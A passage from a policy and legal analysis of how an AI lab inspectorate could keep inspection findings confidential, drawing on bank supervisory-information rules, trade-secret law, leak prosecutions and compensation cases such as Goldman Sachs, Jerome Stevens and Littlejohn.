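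The exceptions mostly cover people the bank needs to operate. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, a bank may share confidential supervisory information with its own directors and staff, and with those of its affiliates (companies under common control with it), if it has a business reason. Its lawyers and auditors may see what they need for their work. Other contractors may see the information only if they have a written contract, need it for the job, and agree in writing to keep it secure. The bank must record what it tells them.

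The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) relaxed these conditions. Banks no longer needed approval before sharing confidential information with contractors, and the agency abandoned a plan to make lawyers and auditors sign special agreements. The FDIC's stricter current rule generally requires a bank to get approval first, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026).

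### Requests, lawsuits and public records

A journalist or investor who wants confidential supervisory information (CSI) must write to the Federal Reserve's General Counsel and show a substantial need that outweighs the need for secrecy. Someone who wants it for a lawsuit must also explain why no other source would do, and promise to seek a court order that keeps it confidential. The rule sets no deadline for the Federal Reserve to answer.

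A banker who receives a subpoena for confidential supervisory information (CSI) must tell the Federal Reserve and "respectfully decline" to hand it over. The banker must keep declining even if a court orders disclosure, unless the order comes from a federal court that gave the Fed a chance to object.

In court, the agency can rely on the bank examination privilege. The appeals court that accepted the argument for candour in 1992 also explained the limits of this privilege. The privilege protects an examiner's opinions and recommendations, but generally not facts. A judge can override it after weighing how relevant the material is, whether the evidence exists elsewhere, how serious the case is, and whether disclosure would make officials timid. The privilege belongs to the agency, so a bank cannot waive it.

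Suppose thieves steal a model, use it to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the lab. An inspector had reported that 40 contractors could open the server holding the weights and that managers seemed careless about it. Under the bank privilege, the hospital could probably get the number of contractors but perhaps not the inspector's opinion of the managers. No established privilege covers AI inspections. A general privilege for the government's internal deliberations might protect some of the inspector's opinions, but Congress would have to act to make the protection as clear as it is in banking.

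The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 8 covers records related to examinations of financial institutions, and courts have read it broadly. Agencies can still choose to release such records, as the Federal Reserve did after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

An AI inspectorate could not use Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act, because a lab is not a financial institution. Exemption 4 would protect the lab's trade secrets and confidential business information, and Exemption 5 would protect some of the inspectorate's internal memos. Neither clearly covers a final finding that a lab's security is poor. Congress could make such findings confidential by statute, but a secrecy law passed since 2009 blocks requests under the Act only if it explicitly cites Exemption 3.

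### The Goldman Sachs case

In July 2014 Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner, joined Goldman Sachs to help advise banks. Jason Gross, a former colleague who still worked at the New York Fed, gave him confidential supervisory documents, which Bansal used in his new job. Goldman fired Bansal that autumn and said it had notified regulators once it learned of the leak.

Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty in November 2015 to misdemeanour theft of government property, and both got probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator in October 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in August 2016. The Federal Reserve found that Goldman's staff had used CSI in presentations to clients and potential clients to win business.

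The fines on Goldman gave every bank a reason to refuse leaked documents, which may prevent more leaks than threatening the people who pass them on. But regulators could punish Goldman because they already supervised it. An AI inspectorate could punish a rival American lab only if Congress gave it that power, and it could do little to a lab in China.

Bansal also received documents, which can be traced. Fines would do less to stop a lab from using training methods that a former inspector remembered, because it would be hard to prove where the lab got them.

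### The changes of 2026

The banks' trade groups requested changes after hackers read the OCC's email, and in July 2026 the three regulators agreed to some of them. A joint statement announced by the FDIC (2026) describes reviewing highly sensitive material at the bank instead of moving it onto agency systems. The regulators also promised to tell a bank about a material breach of its CSI within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them.

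Bank regulators' examples of highly sensitive examination information include network diagrams, the results of simulated attacks, and technical details of specific security weaknesses (Norton, 2026, *Federal Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling of Highly Sensitive Examination Information*). A bank's managers can ask for special handling, and examiners may agree to read summaries or redacted copies, but examiners keep the right to see everything they need.

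The promise has no legal force. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, points out in American Banker's *Regulators answered half of banks’ data-security asks* that banks cannot sue to enforce it.

The FDIC in June and the OCC in August also proposed letting banks share CSI more freely. According to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), both plans would let a bank show CSI, without prior approval, to a potential merger partner or a candidate for a senior executive job. The OCC's plan would also allow sharing with trade associations for limited purposes and would release most records on request after 25 years.

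The OCC would claim ownership only of information that it holds or has barred others from passing on. It would also delete a warning that unauthorised disclosure may be a crime under the law against stealing government property, the offence Bansal and Gross admitted. The OCC says the warning discourages lawful sharing, and that recent court decisions have made it less clear when the law applies. It could still refer extraordinary cases to prosecutors.

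Comments on the OCC's plan closed on 5 October, and two weeks later *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues* (Meyerson and Allexon, 2026) still described the plan as a proposal. The Federal Reserve has not proposed a similar change, although Dailey writes that Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, has repeatedly suggested that the Fed reconsider its rule.

### Who could hear about an insecure server

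Suppose Congress applied a bank confidentiality rule unchanged to AI labs, and an inspector found that 40 contractors could open a complete copy of a model's weights on a backup server. The table shows whom the lab could tell about the finding without asking the agency, under the Federal Reserve's current rule and the OCC's proposal.

| Who wants to know | Federal Reserve's current rule | OCC's proposal |
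|---|---|---|
| The lab's directors and staff | Yes, for a business reason | Yes, if it helps supervision |
| Staff of an affiliate, including one abroad | Yes, for a business reason | Yes, if it helps supervision |
| The lab's lawyers and auditors | Yes, for their work | Yes, at a US firm that signs an agreement |
| The cloud company that runs the server | Yes, with a contract and a secrecy agreement | Yes, if it is a US company and signs an agreement |
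| A candidate for a top executive job | No | Yes, one at a time, with an agreement and the board's approval |
| A rival lab in merger talks | No | Yes, with an agreement and other conditions |
| Another lab using the same backup software | No | No |
| Customers and journalists | No | No |

Either rule would let the lab tell the people who have to repair the server, but could also let it tell many people who don't need the details. The Federal Reserve only requires the bank to have a business reason, and a large company can find a business reason to tell hundreds of people. The worst result in banking might be a damaging news story, whereas any one of those people at the lab could tell a foreign spy which server to attack and whose accounts would give access to it.

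Sharing with affiliates would be a particular problem. Under the OCC's proposal, a company that controls 25% of any class of a lab's voting shares would count as an affiliate. A cloud company with a stake that large might also sell models that compete with the lab's. The OCC proposes no special safeguards for affiliates because it thinks their interests generally match the bank's. It used to restrict sharing with some foreign affiliates, partly because foreign laws protect information differently, but says it has not seen the dangers it was guarding against in practice. Its experience with banks is a poor guide to what a foreign government would do to get a frontier model's weights.

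Sharing confidential supervisory information (CSI) with merger partners and job candidates makes more sense in banking than at an AI lab. A buyer needs to know whether it can fix a bank's problems, and the OCC would require the buyer to use CSI only for that assessment. But a lab's likeliest buyer may be a rival, and its next head of research may come from one. If the deal or the job offer fell through, a regulator with the OCC's powers could order the recipient to return or destroy any documents, but the rival would still know how the lab protects its weights.

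The copied rule would also keep the finding from people who need it. If the fault lay in widely used backup software, other labs would be exposed to the same attack, and the inspected lab could not tell them what the inspector had found. The agency could warn them, because the Federal Reserve's rule lets the regulator disclose such information, but the rule wouldn't require it to.

Finally, the copied rule would leave some of the most dangerous facts unprotected. Suppose an engineer at the lab had described the same server in a memo a month before the inspection. That memo is the lab's own business record, so the lab could send it to anyone. If the engineer later added that the inspector agreed, that addition would be CSI. The rule would control the inspector's opinion more tightly than the server's address. This suits banking, where the regulator's opinion is often what would frighten depositors,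 but not an AI lab, where a spy would want the address.

### Two rules written with other dangers in mind

American law already keeps some information about security weaknesses secret. Under a 2002 law, companies can give the government information that is not normally public about threats to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and communications networks. If it qualifies, it becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), in a programme run by CISA. Agencies cannot release PCII under the Freedom of Information Act. If a company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly against the company in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. An official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job.

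The law also lets the government use PCII to warn other companies or the public, as long as it protects the source and any proprietary details. CISA could therefore tell every lab to check how the shared backup software controls access, without naming the lab where the inspector found the fault.

But PCII covers only what a company volunteers. If an inspector has a legal right to examine the server, the lab is not volunteering its records of that server. Agencies also generally cannot use PCII for regulation without the company's consent, so an inspector who relied on PCII material might be unable to order a repair. A lab could not hide a weakness just by submitting it to CISA first, since the law lets agencies get the same information independently under their other powers.

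Article 78 of the EU AI Act deals more directly with inspection. Since August 2025, it has applied to the European Commission, national authorities and others who help enforce the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, along with public and national security. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it properly and delete it when they no longer need it. The bank rules have no comparable limit on how much an examiner may collect, and mostly govern what happens to the information afterwards.

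The article's secrecy duties do not prevent authorities from issuing warnings. Its protection of trade secrets has an exception, taken from the EU's trade secrets directive, for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

Article 78 is short, though, and leaves much undecided. It doesn't list the people a company may tell about an official's finding or set a deadline for a warning. A Commission official who learned about the insecure server would know to protect the details, but would have to look elsewhere to find out whether and when to alert another lab.

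### A rule for AI labs

A better rule would start by separating material that the bank rules combine. When an inspector reports a weakness, separate documents with different readers should cover the technical details, the finding itself and any public notice.

The technical file about the backup server would give the server's address, the 40 accounts and the missing protections. These are the company's secrets, so the lab should own every copy, including any the inspector makes. If the agency claimed ownership, as the Federal Reserve does, it would strengthen the fear that officials want a lab's technology for themselves. The agency should have the right to use the file only for inspection. Article 78's limits on collecting and keeping data should also apply, and the inspector would normally read the file at the lab.

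The finding would state that the lab's weight storage is seriously insecure and set a deadline for fixing it. The agency should control this document, as bank regulators control their findings, because otherwise a lab could advertise its good results and hide this one.

For the technical file, a list of named people should replace the bank rules' general permission to share. The inspector and the lab's head of security could agree on the names, and an agency security officer could settle disputes within a day or two so that they don't delay the repair. The list would include the engineers making the repair and the cloud company's staff who run the server. The lab's directors should get the finding, since they have to pay for the repair and answer for delays, but they don't need the server's address. Lawyers could read the file in a secure room if the lab faced a lawsuit over it.

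An affiliate's staff should get the technical file only if they are helping with the repair. The OCC's proposal excludes service providers incorporated abroad, but a company's place of incorporation is a poor guide to who works there, so a lab should vet everyone who will see the file, whoever employs them. A potential buyer or executive could learn how many serious findings are open and roughly what they would cost to fix, but not how to exploit them.

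The agency should be required to warn the maker of the shared backup software and the other labs about the fault, without naming the source. The rule could give it three days to do so after confirming the fault. The first lab should also be free to tell the maker itself, since waiting for a government letter would give attackers more time.

The public notice is the hardest to write. Naming the lab while its server is still exposed could invite attacks. Leaving out the name would weaken the pressure to fix the fault, and it would not hide the lab well because there are only a handful of leading ones. The strongest foreign intelligence services probably target all of them already, so naming one may tell those services little, but it could attract criminals who would otherwise look elsewhere. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the six-month deadline for announcing serious findings, but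 to name the lab sooner if it fixes the fault.

That schedule should change if the inspector finds evidence that someone has copied the weights. A stolen model with strong hacking skills threatens hospitals and companies that have never used the lab's products, and keeping the theft secret does not undo it. The agency should promptly announce that a copy has been stolen and what the model can do, so that others can prepare. It might wait a few days if investigators had a realistic chance of recovering the copy before the thief moved it, but it should not wait to spare the lab embarrassment.

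People outside the lab could still ask for more information, and the Federal Reserve's test of substantial need would work reasonably well for these requests if the agency had to answer by a deadline. An official deciding on a request should also consider whether the information would help someone steal weights or training methods. In a lawsuit, a judge could let the parties' experts read the technical file under the same restrictions as an inspector, and keep the inspector's opinions privileged unless the case depended on them.

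Congress could give even honest recipients a reason to take the restrictions seriously by letting the agency fine any American lab that knowingly used another lab's inspection material, as the Federal Reserve fined Goldman. Congress should also make the 72-hour promise enforceable, so that a lab could sue if the agency lost the lab's records and failed to notify it.

The OCC's 25-year limit is much too long for most findings about a lab. An old report on how the agency handled the backup server would help the public judge its inspectors, and be fairly harmless once the lab had replaced the server and retired the model. Five years might be enough, with exceptions for training methods still in use and details that would expose a current defence. Someone other than the inspectors should decide whether an exception applies, because the report might show that the inspectors had ignored a problem.

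## Penalties and remedies when an official leaks a trade secret

In the United States, prosecutors can charge an official who leaks a company's secrets, and the company can sometimes block a release or sue for its losses. But these laws don't always provide both punishment and compensation. An inspector who sells a secret commits a serious crime but probably can't pay for the damage. If an inspector discloses one by accident, the government might have to compensate the company, though the disclosure may not be a crime.

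### Criminal charges

The Trade Secrets Act, reproduced in TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 1905*, is the federal criminal law that most closely fits an inspector who leaks a trade secret. It forbids federal employees to reveal, without legal authority, information about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or finances that they learned through official work. According to *Protection Of Government Property*, part of an archived Justice Department manual, prosecutors must also prove the employee knew that a law, regulation or agency policy forbade the disclosure. An inspector who honestly thought a technique was already public would probably not be guilty.

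The maximum penalty under the Trade Secrets Act is a year in prison and, in most cases, a fine of $100,000. Offenders must also lose their government jobs, but that would do little to deter an inspector about to join a rival lab. The Act covers few contractors. Because it refers to someone "being" an official, it may not cover an inspector who discloses a trade secret after leaving the agency.

Prosecutors rarely use this law. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects federal enforcement records, listed two prosecutions for the 2026 fiscal year as of early August, with almost two months of the year left. Leaks may be rare, or prosecutors may prefer laws with longer sentences.

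Bank examiners have their own offence, section 1906, which covers only disclosure of borrowers' names and the collateral for their loans, according to OpenJurist's *18 USC 1906*. An examiner could describe a bank's weak cyber defences to a stranger without violating section 1906. In the Goldman Sachs case, prosecutors relied on section 641, which punishes theft of government property.

Section 641 would also be hard to use against an inspector who leaks a lab's trade secrets. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York threw out convictions under it in a case about an official who had tipped off investors to planned Medicare payment changes. The court held that this confidential information was not a "thing of value" under the law. Stealing a copy of an inspector's report might still violate section 641, because the report belongs to the agency. But a training method belongs to the lab, and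 letting the lab own every copy of its technical files would make the section even harder to use.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 avoids this problem because it protects secrets regardless of who owns them. Its two offences, in sections 1831 and 1832, carry much longer maximum sentences than the Trade Secrets Act does.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
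| Trade Secrets Act (1905) | A federal employee revealed a company's information and knew this was forbidden | 1 year |
| Bank examiner offence (1906) | An examiner revealed borrowers' names or loan collateral without permission | 1 year |
| Theft of government property (641) | Someone stole, sold or passed on a government record or thing of value | 10 years, or 1 if it was worth $1,000 or less |
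| Theft of trade secrets (1832) | Someone took or passed on a trade secret to benefit anyone but its owner, knowing or intending that this would injure the owner | 10 years |
| Economic espionage (1831) | Someone took or passed on a trade secret, knowing or intending that this would benefit a foreign government or its agents | 15 years |

To get the longest prison sentences, prosecutors must prove what the leaker knew or intended, which can be hard. A judge dismissed the espionage counts against Linwei Ding for lack of such proof, and a jury acquitted John Rogers, the Federal Reserve adviser, of conspiring to commit espionage.

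Section 1833 of the Act exempts otherwise lawful activity by a government body, so an inspector who reads about a training method under a valid inspection law is not stealing it. The exemption would not cover an inspector who sold the method, but it might protect an agency that passed it to the Pentagon if another law allowed that.

Since 2016 the same section has also given people immunity under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer could show an inspector evidence of a crime without fear of a trade-secrets lawsuit. But the immunity does not cover disclosures to the press, and it may not protect an engineer who reports a dangerous model if no law has been broken.

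### Stopping a planned release

A company would usually rather keep its secret than see someone punished for revealing it. *Chrysler Corporation v. Brown* (1979) set out how it can try to prevent disclosure. Chrysler had given the government reports on its employment of women and minorities, as federal contractors had to, and sued when officials planned to release them. The Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold business secrets but does not require them to. It also held that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, because that is a criminal law.

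The Court still allowed companies to challenge an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful decisions. According to the Justice Department's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004), companies that sue to stop a release usually argue that it would violate the Trade Secrets Act. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington made this argument much stronger by ruling that the Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4, which protects business secrets from information requests. An agency therefore can't choose to release such secrets unless another law permits it.

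Companies gained more protection under FOIA in 2019, when the Supreme Court rejected a rule that had often required them to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) argues that the decision made it easier for firms to hide health risks and failures of oversight, though two later appeals court rulings could limit its effect. Ropes & Gray's *Protecting Trade Secrets in FDA Submissions from FOIA Disclosure* (2025) explains that agencies must also reasonably foresee harm before they withhold anything, a condition Congress added in 2016. A lab should have little trouble meeting these tests for an unpublished training method.

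The company also has to learn about a release in time. According to Skadden's *Protecting Trade Secrets Disclosed To The FDA* (2018), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may give a company only five working days to object. An AI lab might need longer to work out whether a few paragraphs in a technical report would help a competitor.

None of this stops an inspector from telling a trade secret to a friend at another lab. The lab that owned the secret would have to sue the recipient instead, under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A judge can order a rival not to use a stolen method, and in extraordinary cases can have copies seized without warning. An order not to use the method would be hard to enforce if it existed only in a few researchers' heads.

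### Making the government pay

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may owe compensation if it takes one. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, which the agency could use to assess competitors' products and sometimes disclose. Monsanto's rights depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, the law specified how the agency might use companies' data, and Monsanto could not reasonably expect more secrecy than the law provided.

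An AI inspection law should therefore state what inspectors must keep secret and what they may share. A lab would have a strong claim if the agency broke an explicit promise, but a much weaker one if it had known from the law that the agency would warn other labs about a fault. However, Monsanto chose to submit its data to get permission to sell pesticides, whereas a lab that had to admit inspectors to stay in business might argue that it had no real choice.

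A company must also show that the secret was its own. Vanda, a drug company, claimed that the FDA had disclosed its manufacturing secrets, and the Court of Federal Claims let part of the case proceed, according to Pink Sheet's *Trade Secrets In Court*. Generics Bulletin's *Vanda Loses US Trade Secrets Battle On Fanapt And Hetlioz ANDA Products* reports that the government eventually won because the FDA had proposed the specifications. A lab could face the same problem if an inspector had suggested the security fix or testing method that later leaked.

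For a careless leak, the more natural claim is under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The United States is normally immune from lawsuits, but this Act lets people sue it over harm done by federal employees in the course of their jobs, if state law would make a private person liable for the same conduct. The Act does not cover harm done by contractors. It also bars claims over decisions that involve judgement about public policy, and claims for certain deliberate wrongs, including misrepresentation and interference with contracts.

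*Jerome Stevens v. FDA* tested whether those exceptions protect an agency that publishes a company's secret. Jerome Stevens, a small New York company, had told the FDA how it made Unithroid, a thyroid drug. The agency approved the drug on 21 August 2000 and put the manufacturing secrets on its website the next day. The company discovered the disclosure in December and repeatedly asked the FDA to remove the information. Some of it stayed online until late January 2001, five months after it was posted.

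Jerome Stevens had to bring a claim to the FDA before it could sue. Life Extension Magazine reported that the FDA had until 26 September 2002 to respond. Six days after that deadline, the company sued for more than $1.3 billion. The trial court dismissed the case. It attributed the company's losses to a different FDA decision, which let competitors keep selling unapproved thyroid drugs, and held that the Act protected that decision as a policy judgement.

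The appeals court disagreed in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2005). Judge Judith Rogers reasoned that publishing the secrets could have hurt the company even if its competitors had received no extra time. Both sides seemed to accept that the disclosure was not a policy judgement, since federal law forbade it. The Act's list of excluded wrongs also does not include misappropriating a trade secret, so it did not matter whether the FDA had posted the information by accident or on purpose.

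That ruling let two claims go ahead but awarded the company nothing. The FDA said it had checked competitors' applications and found that none used the secrets. The appeals court considered this finding irrelevant at such an early stage, but it could have badly damaged the company's case later. Petrillo (2005), in *Another View*, pointed out that Jerome Stevens would still have to prove its losses at trial. Published accounts of the case generally stop there, and it is unclear whether the company received any money.

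The government has paid at least one large claim of this kind, giving Northrop Grumman $45 million in 2014 over allegations that federal agencies had misappropriated trade secrets from a weather-satellite programme. The payment became public only when a reporter obtained records of it, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2015).

An access agreement between the lab and the agency could change which court hears a claim. According to IPWatchdog, the boat builder United States Marine sued under the Tort Claims Act because the Navy had given the company's drawings to a rival. The company won damages at trial, but appeals courts sent the dispute to the Court of Federal Claims because the Navy's duty of secrecy came from a contract. An agreement that named the court and the remedy could spare a lab years of argument over where to sue.

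### Littlejohn and the tax leaks

Tax law treats leaks more severely than the Trade Secrets Act does. Disclosing a tax return without permission carries up to five years in prison, and the offence covers contractors. Victims can also claim $1,000 for each unauthorised disclosure without proving a loss, or more if they can prove a larger loss. Charles Littlejohn's leaks led to both a prosecution and claims for damages.

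Littlejohn took a job in 2017 as a consultant to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) so that he could steal President Trump's tax returns. He worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and planned his searches to avoid suspicion, according to KSAT's *US Treasury Department ends contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton* (2026). He gave Trump's returns to *The New York Times* in 2019. He also gave ProPublica records on about 7,600 of the richest Americans and about 600 entities.

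He pleaded guilty in 2023 to one count, and the trial judge said she was "perplexed" that prosecutors had not brought more. In 2024 she gave him the maximum sentence of five years. A federal appeals court upheld it on 17 July 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Upholds 5-Year Sentence for Leaker*, 2026), and he is scheduled for release on 8 August 2027 (Free Beacon, *Appeals Court Affirms 5-Year Prison Term for Source who Leaked Tax Info*). One count under the Trade Secrets Act would have brought at most a year.

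The victims have fared very differently. Ken Griffin, a billionaire investor, sued the IRS in 2022. He dropped the case a year and a half later in return for an apology and a promise of better data security, but got no money.

In August 2026, however, the Justice Department offered $500,000 each to five less prominent plaintiffs in another case, *Safe Harbor*. Each had alleged two disclosures, worth a total of $2,000 under the statute, so each offer was 250 times that amount. ProPublica's *The Trump DOJ Quietly Intervened to Ink a Huge Payout* reports that two political appointees made the offers and that one plaintiff works as a golf professional at a Trump club. A Justice Department lawyer had earlier argued that the government was not responsible for a contractor, but the judge refused to dismiss the case. ProPublica published the leaked records, so it has an interest in the story, but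 it cites court documents for the size and timing of the offers.

Trump sued the IRS and the Treasury in January 2026 for at least $10 billion. Legal experts thought his case was weak because Littlejohn was a contractor and the time limit for suing might have passed (KIOS, *Judge dismisses Trump's IRS lawsuit, paving the way for a settlement*, 2026). In May he dropped the suit under a deal with the Justice Department. He and the other plaintiffs would get an apology but no money, and the government would set up a $1.776 billion fund for people who claimed that earlier administrations had targeted them (CBS News, *Trump settles $10 billion lawsuit against IRS over tax returns*). The White House abandoned the fund after objections in Congress.

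In July Judge Kathleen Williams found that the two sides had never really been opponents, since Trump controlled the agencies he was suing. She called the suit an attempt to lend legitimacy to the agreement (Rainey, 2026, *Judge Blasts Trump's 'Improper' $10 Billion Lawsuit Against IRS*). She barred the parties from citing the agreement in official proceedings as a settlement of the case, and referred one of Trump's lawyers to the Florida Bar. On 29 September an appeals court refused to suspend these sanctions (Scripps News, *Appeals court rejects bid to block sanctions*). A month later the government asked the same court to overturn the order (Glover, 2026, *Gov't Urges 11th Circ. To Lift Sanctions Over Trump-IRS Deal*). The appeal was still pending in early November.

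These cases suggest that a right to compensation can be abused. An administration could pay a friendly lab generously for a minor leak and spend years fighting a claim from a lab that criticized it. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a judge to approve any large payment over an inspection leak, after hearing from someone independent of both the lab and the administration.

### A training method worth $1 billion

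Suppose a lab invents a training method that it expects to add $1 billion in profit over two years if nobody else has it. An inspector tells a researcher at a rival lab how the method works. The rival uses it in its next model, wins customers who would have brought the first lab $400 million in profit, and saves $250 million in research costs. These figures are invented.

The lab could not claim the whole $1 billion, because it still has the method and earns the other $600 million. The table assumes that the rival kept the method to itself. If the rival published it, every competitor could use it, and the loss might be much closer to $1 billion.

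| Who pays | What the lab must prove | Most it could recover | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | It used the secret and knew, or should have known, that the inspector had to keep it | $650 million, or $1.95 billion if the theft was wilful and malicious | The rival may say it invented the method itself |
| The inspector | They deliberately revealed the secret for their own purposes | The same on paper | The inspector could not pay |
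| The government, under the Tort Claims Act | The inspector revealed the secret while doing their job, and this caused the loss | $400 million | A deliberate sale probably falls outside the job |
| The government, for taking property | The agency itself disclosed or used the secret after the law had promised secrecy | The value the secret lost | An unauthorised leak is probably not a government taking |

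The rival would owe more than the government because the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the lab recover both its own losses and the rival's savings, without counting any money twice. If the rival acted maliciously, a court can also award punitive damages of up to twice that amount. The Tort Claims Act covers only the lab's own losses and allows no punitive damages. The lab could not collect the same $400 million from more than one defendant.

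Before suing anyone, the lab would have to show that the method was secret and that the lab had taken reasonable steps to protect it. Showing the method to an inspector who had a legal duty of confidentiality should not count against the lab, but letting hundreds of contractors read it might. Marking documents as secret and logging what each inspector opened would help the lab show that it had taken reasonable steps.

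The lab would then have to connect the leak to the rival's model. It would be persuasive evidence if the inspector met the researcher on 3 March and the rival's records show that it started testing the method on 6 March, after months of work on something else. But if the rival had already run similar experiments in January, the lab might lose even if the inspector admitted talking, since inventing the same method independently is legal. A lab could get an American rival's records through the courts but might never see a Chinese rival's.

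The government's liability depends heavily on why the inspector talked. If the inspector let the method slip in a question during an official visit to the rival, they were doing their job, so a 1988 law would generally protect them from a personal lawsuit and make the United States the defendant. If they sold the method for $500,000, a court would probably decide that they were acting for themselves. California law defines what counts as part of a job fairly broadly, so a lab there would have some chance of holding the government liable even then.

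A lab might instead accuse the agency of hiring a dishonest inspector or ignoring warnings. That claim would be hard to win, because courts often treat hiring and supervision as policy judgements that the Tort Claims Act protects from lawsuits. The lab would have a stronger case if the agency had broken a specific rule, such as a requirement to suspend an inspector who hid a foreign contact.

To use the Tort Claims Act, the lab would have to file a claim for a specific sum within two years and give the agency six months to respond. A judge would then decide the case without a jury. A $400 million award would be almost nine times what Northrop received. Rupa Bhattacharyya, a former Justice Department lawyer who evaluated claims against the government, told NPR that even the most serious claims almost never led to payouts above $10 million.

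The lab has the best chance of recovering money from the rival, but only if American courts can reach the rival and the lab can prove what the rival knew. If the inspector was a spy who passed the method to a foreign state, prosecutors could seek up to 15 years in prison, and the lab would probably recover almost nothing. A criminal court can order restitution, but in Ding's case it came to only about $189,000.

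Congress could make the United States liable whenever an inspector, whether an employee or a contractor, deliberately or accidentally leaks a secret learned on the job. Taxpayers might then have to cover enormous losses. A cap of perhaps $100 million per leak would limit the bill and still give the agency a strong reason to supervise its inspectors. Payments of $1,000, as in tax law, would barely compensate a company that had lost $400 million.

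### Europe and Britain

The European Union must compensate people for damage that its institutions or staff cause in carrying out their duties. A lab would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, actual damage, and a direct link between the two. Article 78 of the AI Act could be that rule, and EU officials also have a general duty of secrecy that continues after they leave. Officials are normally immune from lawsuits over their official acts, so the lab would sue the Union in the EU's own courts. It could sue a rival in national courts under laws based on the EU's trade secrets directive.

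The European Commission has had to pay compensation for breaching confidentiality. Stanley Adams, an employee of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the Commission documents about the company's illegal pricing practices. Commission officials passed on copies that helped the company identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the EU's top court held the Commission liable for only half his losses because he had also failed to protect himself. A court might similarly reduce a lab's compensation if the lab had neglected to mark its secrets.

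In 1979, a British court ruled in the case of a student accused of stealing the contents of an exam paper that confidential information is not property under the law of theft. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers subjects such as defence and intelligence but not commercial secrets in general. An inspector who gave a training method to a friend at a British start-up might therefore avoid a serious charge, though if the start-up paid for it, both could face up to ten years for bribery. Giving the method to a foreign power is a crime under the National Security Act 2023, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

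The lab could sue for breach of confidence. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2016 that officials owe a duty of confidence, when it ruled that the head of the tax authority should not have discussed an investment company's affairs with journalists, even off the record. But in 2020 the same court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who had published his colleagues' payroll data out of spite. A British agency could use that ruling to argue that it is not liable for an inspector who leaked secrets because of a personal grudge.

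## Sharing findings with other agencies, legislatures and allies

Many of the people who could act on an inspector's findings work outside the inspecting agency. Onward sharing means passing those findings to another agency, a legislature or a foreign government. The lab has little say over most of these recipients, and the inspecting agency can't always control what they do with the findings.

Suppose an inspector finds that an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, broke into copies of hospital networks in 14 of 20 tests. The model used a previously unknown flaw in remote-access software that hospitals in many countries rely on. The inspector's agency could share only its conclusion that the model gives serious help with cyberattacks. It could add a warning naming the software and describing the flaw. Or it could send the full file, including working attack code and the training details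 that explain how the model became so good at hacking.

### Other federal agencies

CISA would have the most urgent need for a warning about software flaws, because it helps companies and agencies fix them. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and distribute fixes, with advice from CISA and the NSA and voluntary help from industry.

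The Trade Secrets Act could prevent inspectors from sharing findings with other agencies. The OCC's *Federal Statutes Affecting Information Sharing* (2001) lists it first among laws that restrict what federal agencies may pass on. An inspector who sent CISA the full file without legal authority might therefore break the same criminal law as one who gave it to a friend. A law creating the inspectorate should name the agencies that may receive findings. The inspectorate could still refuse to share unless the president or Congress ordered it to, but the lab usually could not stop a lawful transfer.

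Sharing could also cause the lab to lose attorney-client privilege, which normally lets a company keep its lawyers' advice out of court. Suppose the file includes advice on whether the lab must tell the hospitals. A company that shows such advice to an outsider usually loses the privilege, and most federal appeals courts apply that rule even when the outsider is a government agency. A hospital that later sued the lab might then be able to read the advice.

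Banks don't face this problem with their regulators. Under 12 USC 1828(x), a bank that gives information to its regulator keeps any privilege it could claim against everyone else. Under 12 USC 1821(t), a banking agency does not waive a privilege by passing the information to another federal agency. The advice could therefore go from a bank to the OCC and on to the Justice Department without becoming available to people suing the bank. These statutes preserve the privilege but do not limit what the Justice Department may do with the advice.

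An AI inspectorate would not be on either statute's list of agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had the same problem at first, because Congress left it off the list in 1828(x) when creating it. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* describes a bulletin that the bureau issued in January 2012 to calm the resulting concerns. Congress added the bureau to the list that December.

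Another banking statute, 12 USC 1828b, gives an agency some control over data it has shared. It covers data shared with the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission for merger reviews, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law. Under the text on GovInfo, the recipient must keep the data confidential and, before passing them to a third party, must notify the agency that supplied them and let it object. The same rule would suit the hospital finding, as long as an objection could not delay an urgent warning for long.

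### Uses the inspector did not intend

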